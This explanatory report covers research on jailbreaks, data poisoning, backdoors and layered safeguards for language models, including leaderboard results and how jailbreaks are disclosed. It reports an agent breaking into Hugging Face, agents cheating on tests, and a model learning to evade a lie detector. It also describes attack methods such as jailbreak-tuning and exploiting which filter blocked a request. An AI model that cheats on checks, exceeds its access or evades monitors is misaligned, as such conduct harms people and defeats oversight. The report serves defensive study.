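Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size, so the attacker could always match a tenfold increase in the defender's compute with a smaller increase. They plotted the curves without giving a number for the slope, s. If s were 0.8, for example, the attacker would need 6.3 times as much compute, and if s were 0.5, 3.2 times. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. These results were less favourable than Gleave's statement in October 2024 that doubling the defender's compute would double the compute the attacker needs.

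Attackers also start out needing far less compute than defenders. On the spam task, the defender used roughly a ten-thousandth to a hundredth of pretraining compute, while an attack on one input used roughly a hundred-millionth to a millionth. Gleave called this inefficiency "a big problem", though he noted that leading developers have far more compute than FAR.AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because they use their compute once to protect every copy of a model, while these attackers have to start again with each new input.

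Howe and colleagues see a possible way for defenders to win. When defenders used the same share of pretraining compute, attackers needed a larger share to break larger models than smaller ones. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. But the prediction extends a trend in small classifiers far beyond the sizes tested. It also seems to depend on larger models starting out more robust, since adversarial training did not improve them at a faster rate. Gleave was less hopeful in his 2024 talk, where he argued that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance between attackers and defenders stays about the same.

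### From small classifiers to chat models

The study is most relevant to content filters and reward models, which are also classifiers. Its results are harder to apply to chat assistants, which can fail in many more ways than choosing the wrong label. People often break assistants by inventing a persuasive scenario, which takes more ingenuity than computing power. Users of a closed model also cannot see its gradients, so they cannot run the study's strongest attack directly.

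Gleave expected scale to affect these kinds of attack differently. He thought enough adversarial training should get rid of attacks that add meaningless strings, but attacks that resemble social engineering might become more effective, because more capable models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data. Howe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil and colleagues as an example of a problem that grows with scale. It found that attacks that fill a long input with examples of bad behaviour worked better on larger models.

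The defence in the study was also basic. Newer methods find attacks to train on with less compute by altering a model's internal state directly, and they might shift the slope in the defender's favour. Besides training, developers now monitor a model's input, reasoning and output, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave.

Scale can also mean giving a model more computation each time it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues found evidence that this can reliably improve robustness. Howe and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from size alone. The findings are compatible, since a larger model does not necessarily use its extra capacity to check whether a request is suspicious. However, more search weakened the cyclic attack on KataGo without stopping it, so extra computation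 may not be enough to make a model robust.

### When attackers can change the model

These attacks did not change the model itself, but some attackers can change it, by planting harmful material in its training data or by paying to train it further through a developer's fine-tuning service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are more vulnerable to such data poisoning. Earlier evidence was mixed and came from only two experiments on three sizes of a single model.

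The researchers fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. The poisoning represented three scenarios. In the first, a customer deliberately removes a model's safety training. In the second, a company accidentally uses politically slanted data. In the third, an outsider plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

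The researchers scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and took the difference. They then fitted

learned harm = α + β log N,

adjusting for the model series and the share of poisoned data. A positive β means that larger models absorbed more of the harmful behaviour. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

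| Scenario | β after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate removal of safety training | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Accidental political slant | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Planted backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the regression uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.15 to the score in the first row. Larger models learned harmful behaviour faster, but the effect was moderate, and the backdoor result could be due to chance.

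Google's Gemma 2 series appeared to show the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Without it, the overall trend looked stronger and was significant in all three scenarios after every pass except the first in the backdoor scenario. But dropping a series because it does not fit is weak support for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's smallest model may have been unusually vulnerable, in which case the larger ones were not especially robust.

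Bowen and colleagues' leading explanation for the general trend is that larger models need fewer examples to learn anything. The same property helped larger models become robust after fewer rounds of adversarial training. It benefits whoever controls the training data, whether defender or attacker. Another possible explanation is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They proposed testing this by checking whether larger models learn harmless new behaviour equally quickly.

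Every model in the study trained on 5,000 examples, so the study could not show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of the models to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

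This makes a low share of poisoned data much less reassuring. Bowen and colleagues had worried that their lowest share, 0.5%, was far above what an outsider could plant in a huge collection of web text. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, the outsider needs to plant about the same number however large the collection grows, while a defender has more data to inspect. However, the 2025 experiments support only part of the earlier conclusion, because they do not show that larger models need fewer poisoned documents.

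Fine-tuning services give attackers a more direct route, because the customer chooses the data. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's safeguards. By the time of the poisoning study, OpenAI was also checking fine-tuned versions of its newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and disabling those that behaved harmfully.

Bowen and colleagues got past these checks on GPT-4o with jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests with the jailbreak but no fine-tuning, and only 4% after jailbreak-tuning. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the result is evidence only about its 2024 checks.

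## Layered safeguards and Gleave's change of mind, 2025 to 2026

Refusal training never made language models reliably resistant to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer wanted it to refuse. This mattered more as models learned enough biology and computer security to help with serious attacks. Researchers had invented stronger kinds of training, but McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) wrote in *STACK* that they knew of no major developer using them, perhaps because such training made models refuse too many harmless requests.

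Developers instead put more defences around the model. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. Gleave explained on The Cognitive Revolution that some developers monitor a model's input, reasoning and output, and also watch accounts for suspicious behaviour over time. He said they also use probes, which are small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output.

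### What extra layers buy

Suppose three layers miss fractions m₁, m₂ and m₃ of attacks. If their failures are independent, the fraction that gets past all three is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% get through all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Real systems fall between these extremes. Gleave warned that probes can make layers more likely to miss the same attacks, because several defences end up relying on the same internal activity in the model.

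Developers keep their own systems private, so McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Oxford, built an open-source one around Qwen3-14B, a freely downloadable model. It returns an answer r to a request q only if

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(r) < t_out,

where f_in and f_out are harmfulness scores from the input and output filters, and t_in and t_out are the cut-offs. The output filter never sees the request, so an input that fools the first filter cannot directly fool the second. The researchers set the cut-offs so that every version refused 15% of a sample of harmless requests. They acknowledge that this is too many for most products and makes the defender's job easier.

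Many downloadable filters did badly even against simple attacks. The best was a general-purpose Gemma 2 model that the researchers had only given a few examples to follow. It beat ShieldGemma, a specialist filter that Google had trained from the same model, and three existing attacks never succeeded against it on a set of requests for help with catastrophic harm.

McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack for layered systems. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests, or 33% when they prepared it without access to the target. As with the Go defences, blocking every old attack was little evidence that the system would block new ones.

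In the 71% test, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. Knowing this undoes much of the benefit of having several layers. A lock with three ten-digit dials takes up to 1,000 tries to open, but only 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Systems should therefore respond the same way whichever layer blocks a request, and developers should be wary of offering their filters as separate services on which attackers can practise. The 33% result suggests that secrecy helps but is not enough.

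One layer can also block harmful requests that another lets through by accident. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. An early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when the outer biological filters were switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied a version that also refused without the filters.

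### Effort and capability

UK AISI has attacked most leading developers' models, which gives it unusually good evidence on whether capable models are harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes using a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts the difference at 40-fold and says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

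Davies attributed the improvement to developers' effort. In a public contest that UK AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, were only slightly harder to attack. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and hours of work is a rough measure of robustness, as Davies acknowledged. But he also gave an example that holds capability constant, in which the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A general gain in intelligence would not produce this gap, but the special effort developers had put into biology could explain it. This fits the earlier scaling studies, which found that size alone did not reliably protect models.

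### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI made a more systematic comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500.

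The researchers tried these attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first ran each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Such an attack is much more useful to a criminal than one that happens to get a single answer, because a real project involves many questions.

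Automated graders counted an answer as a successful attack only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. When people checked 600 responses, the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
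|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but succeeded more often. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93.

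Results were better in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Gleave says this is because developers began with biology, and because harmful requests are easier to separate from harmless ones there than in chemistry. The expert found 10 universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5. Both patterns are to be expected if robustness comes from targeted work.

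In the technical results, $58 was the average cost of finding an attack on Grok that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes this result more loosely, as $58 for an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain.

### How zero successes become a cost

The figures for Grok and Gemini are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This calculation fails when the number is zero, so Timm and colleagues used a model of a careful attacker. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and pays for a full test only if at least half succeed. The full test uses 103 requests, enough to distinguish reasonably well between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is

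cost = c × k × (n / W) × d,

where c is the price of one request, k is the average number of requests used per attack, n is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number of them that one would expect to pass both tests. The last term, d, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another.

If nothing works, W is zero and the cost is infinite. The researchers therefore replaced W with the largest value that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing. If a fraction p of all such attacks works, the chance that n random ones all fail is

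(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This chance falls to 5% when np = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. For 1,000 random attacks, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work. An attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works, and testing that many would cost $14,200, which is the floor.

The floor depends on how many attacks Timm and colleagues tested, so it is not an estimate of what it costs to break Claude or GPT. If they tested ten times as many and still found no working attack, it would rise about tenfold without any change in the models. They give the same figure wherever they found none, including biology for Grok, so it cannot show which of those safeguards is strongest. The floor also applies to the average attacker, and some would succeed sooner. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one in their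 first 100 tries.

Outside biology, the same method gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Changing the method therefore changes the prices but not the ranking. For cyberattack help from Grok, FAR.AI's launch post gives $24, while the fuller method gives $206. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

### What the ranking leaves out

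The test deliberately used easy attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on this scale. Adaptive attacks change in response to the target's answers and are often the most effective against well-defended models. By August 2026, someone had found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 days after its June release because of a cyber jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30 once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

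The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaking can make a model less competent, and a group at ETH Zurich measured drops in accuracy of up to 92%. But later work at Anthropic found that this effect had almost vanished in newer models, so Gleave advises against relying on it.

FAR.AI is not a complete outsider either, since it tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. But *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, gives its ranking some outside support, also putting Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

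Gray Swan has since tested several newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are not comparable with counts of universal jailbreaks, so they do not show whether Google has closed the gap. Even a low rate can leave a substantial risk, because attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker roughly even odds of at least one success in 50 tries.

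Gray Swan also held a public contest from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 1,179 people succeeded at least once. All 24 ranked models failed at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Why Gleave changed his mind

For most of a decade, Gleave was convinced that attackers would keep the advantage, and in 2023 he gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before transformative AI. But in 2026, he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that for detailed, multi-turn help with harmful requests, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

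Gleave's main reason is that misuse requires much more from an attacker than fooling an image classifier does. A tiny change to a picture only has to flip one label, while someone seeking help with a weapon needs the model to understand the goal and give coherent help for thousands of words without a monitor noticing. Reasoning gives monitors another chance to catch misuse, because FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak the model itself but find it hard to stop it from writing about the harmful plan as it reasons. If Gleave could have only one defence, he would make the model reason and have a monitor read the whole transcript. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse.

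This may explain why FAR.AI's scaling experiments looked worse for defenders. Most of those attacks also needed to change only one label, and there was no second layer to catch them.

Davies is less hopeful, based on similar evidence. In his experience, attackers develop better methods whenever defences improve, and he thought in December 2025 that developers were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. The two views are compatible if the goal of defence is to make attacks take more effort. Gleave says a determined expert still needs only weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The 40-fold increase at UK AISI measures the attackers' effort but not what the developers spent, so it does not show whether an extra dollar helps attackers or defenders more.

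Gleave is more pessimistic about dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends. A developer can block a wide range of biology questions with tolerable drawbacks, though Gleave complained that Fable 5 treated his question about fermenting sake as a biological risk. The same approach would ruin a coding assistant, because malicious software can look much like ordinary system software. Broad blocking can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, closed models refused to help investigate, so OpenAI used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

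For these cases, Gleave looks to stronger defences in society. Programmers can rewrite vulnerable software and prove parts of it correct, but nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. Even when a software security update is available, some hospitals take more than a year to install it.

Open-weight models are his other exception. Whoever runs one can leave out the filters and monitors, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). FAR.AI left such models out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, much of the remaining misuse would move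 to open-weight models.

### Does the new view apply to helpers?

In 2023 Gleave was more worried about a main system exploiting the helper that trains it than about outsiders tricking the main system. His new optimism is mostly about outsiders, and the reasons for it don't apply well to his earlier worry. A model in training can make an enormous number of attempts, and each one gets a score that guides the next. It can also succeed with any answer that the helper wrongly scores highly, while an outsider seeking help with a weapon needs a coherent answer.

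FAR.AI has studied one such helper, the lie detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that using a lie detector in training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how the training works.

Models also cheat on the tests developers set them. Gleave regards the Hugging Face break-in as an example. In his view, a model that might once have edited its own tests could now find an unknown flaw in widely used software and break into another company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which he considers a failure of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In Gray Swan's tests of ordinary tasks, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

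Layered safeguards may still help after training. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers could use them to protect an AI system that monitors another. That matches Gleave's 2023 advice to isolate checking tools, though isolation does not work for reward models.

### What FAR.AI now asks for

FAR.AI's proposals concentrate on misuse, where it thinks existing methods would make a large difference. Alongside the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to meet it, including monitors for reasoning and internal activity, independent input and output filters, and tests that combine attacks. Attackers can break a model that fails the standard with methods that competitors already stop, but passing does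 not certify that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

It also wants a better way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them, and that their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks imposed strict confidentiality. A researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the others. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that reporting programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixes take long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can use a few examples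 to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

They ask developers to accept reports year-round, publish how they judge severity, share findings with one another, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, alert every affected company, and set a limited period of secrecy. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988.

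Neither measure helps much with models that people can download and alter. FAR.AI is offering $2 million in grants for research on those models. Gleave is most hopeful about removing dangerous material from the training data, so that a model never learns it, and about safety training that is harder to undo. Developers hesitate to experiment with the most expensive stage of training, but he estimates that FAR.AI could train a near-copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model for about $100,000 a run, and a much larger model for about $2 million.
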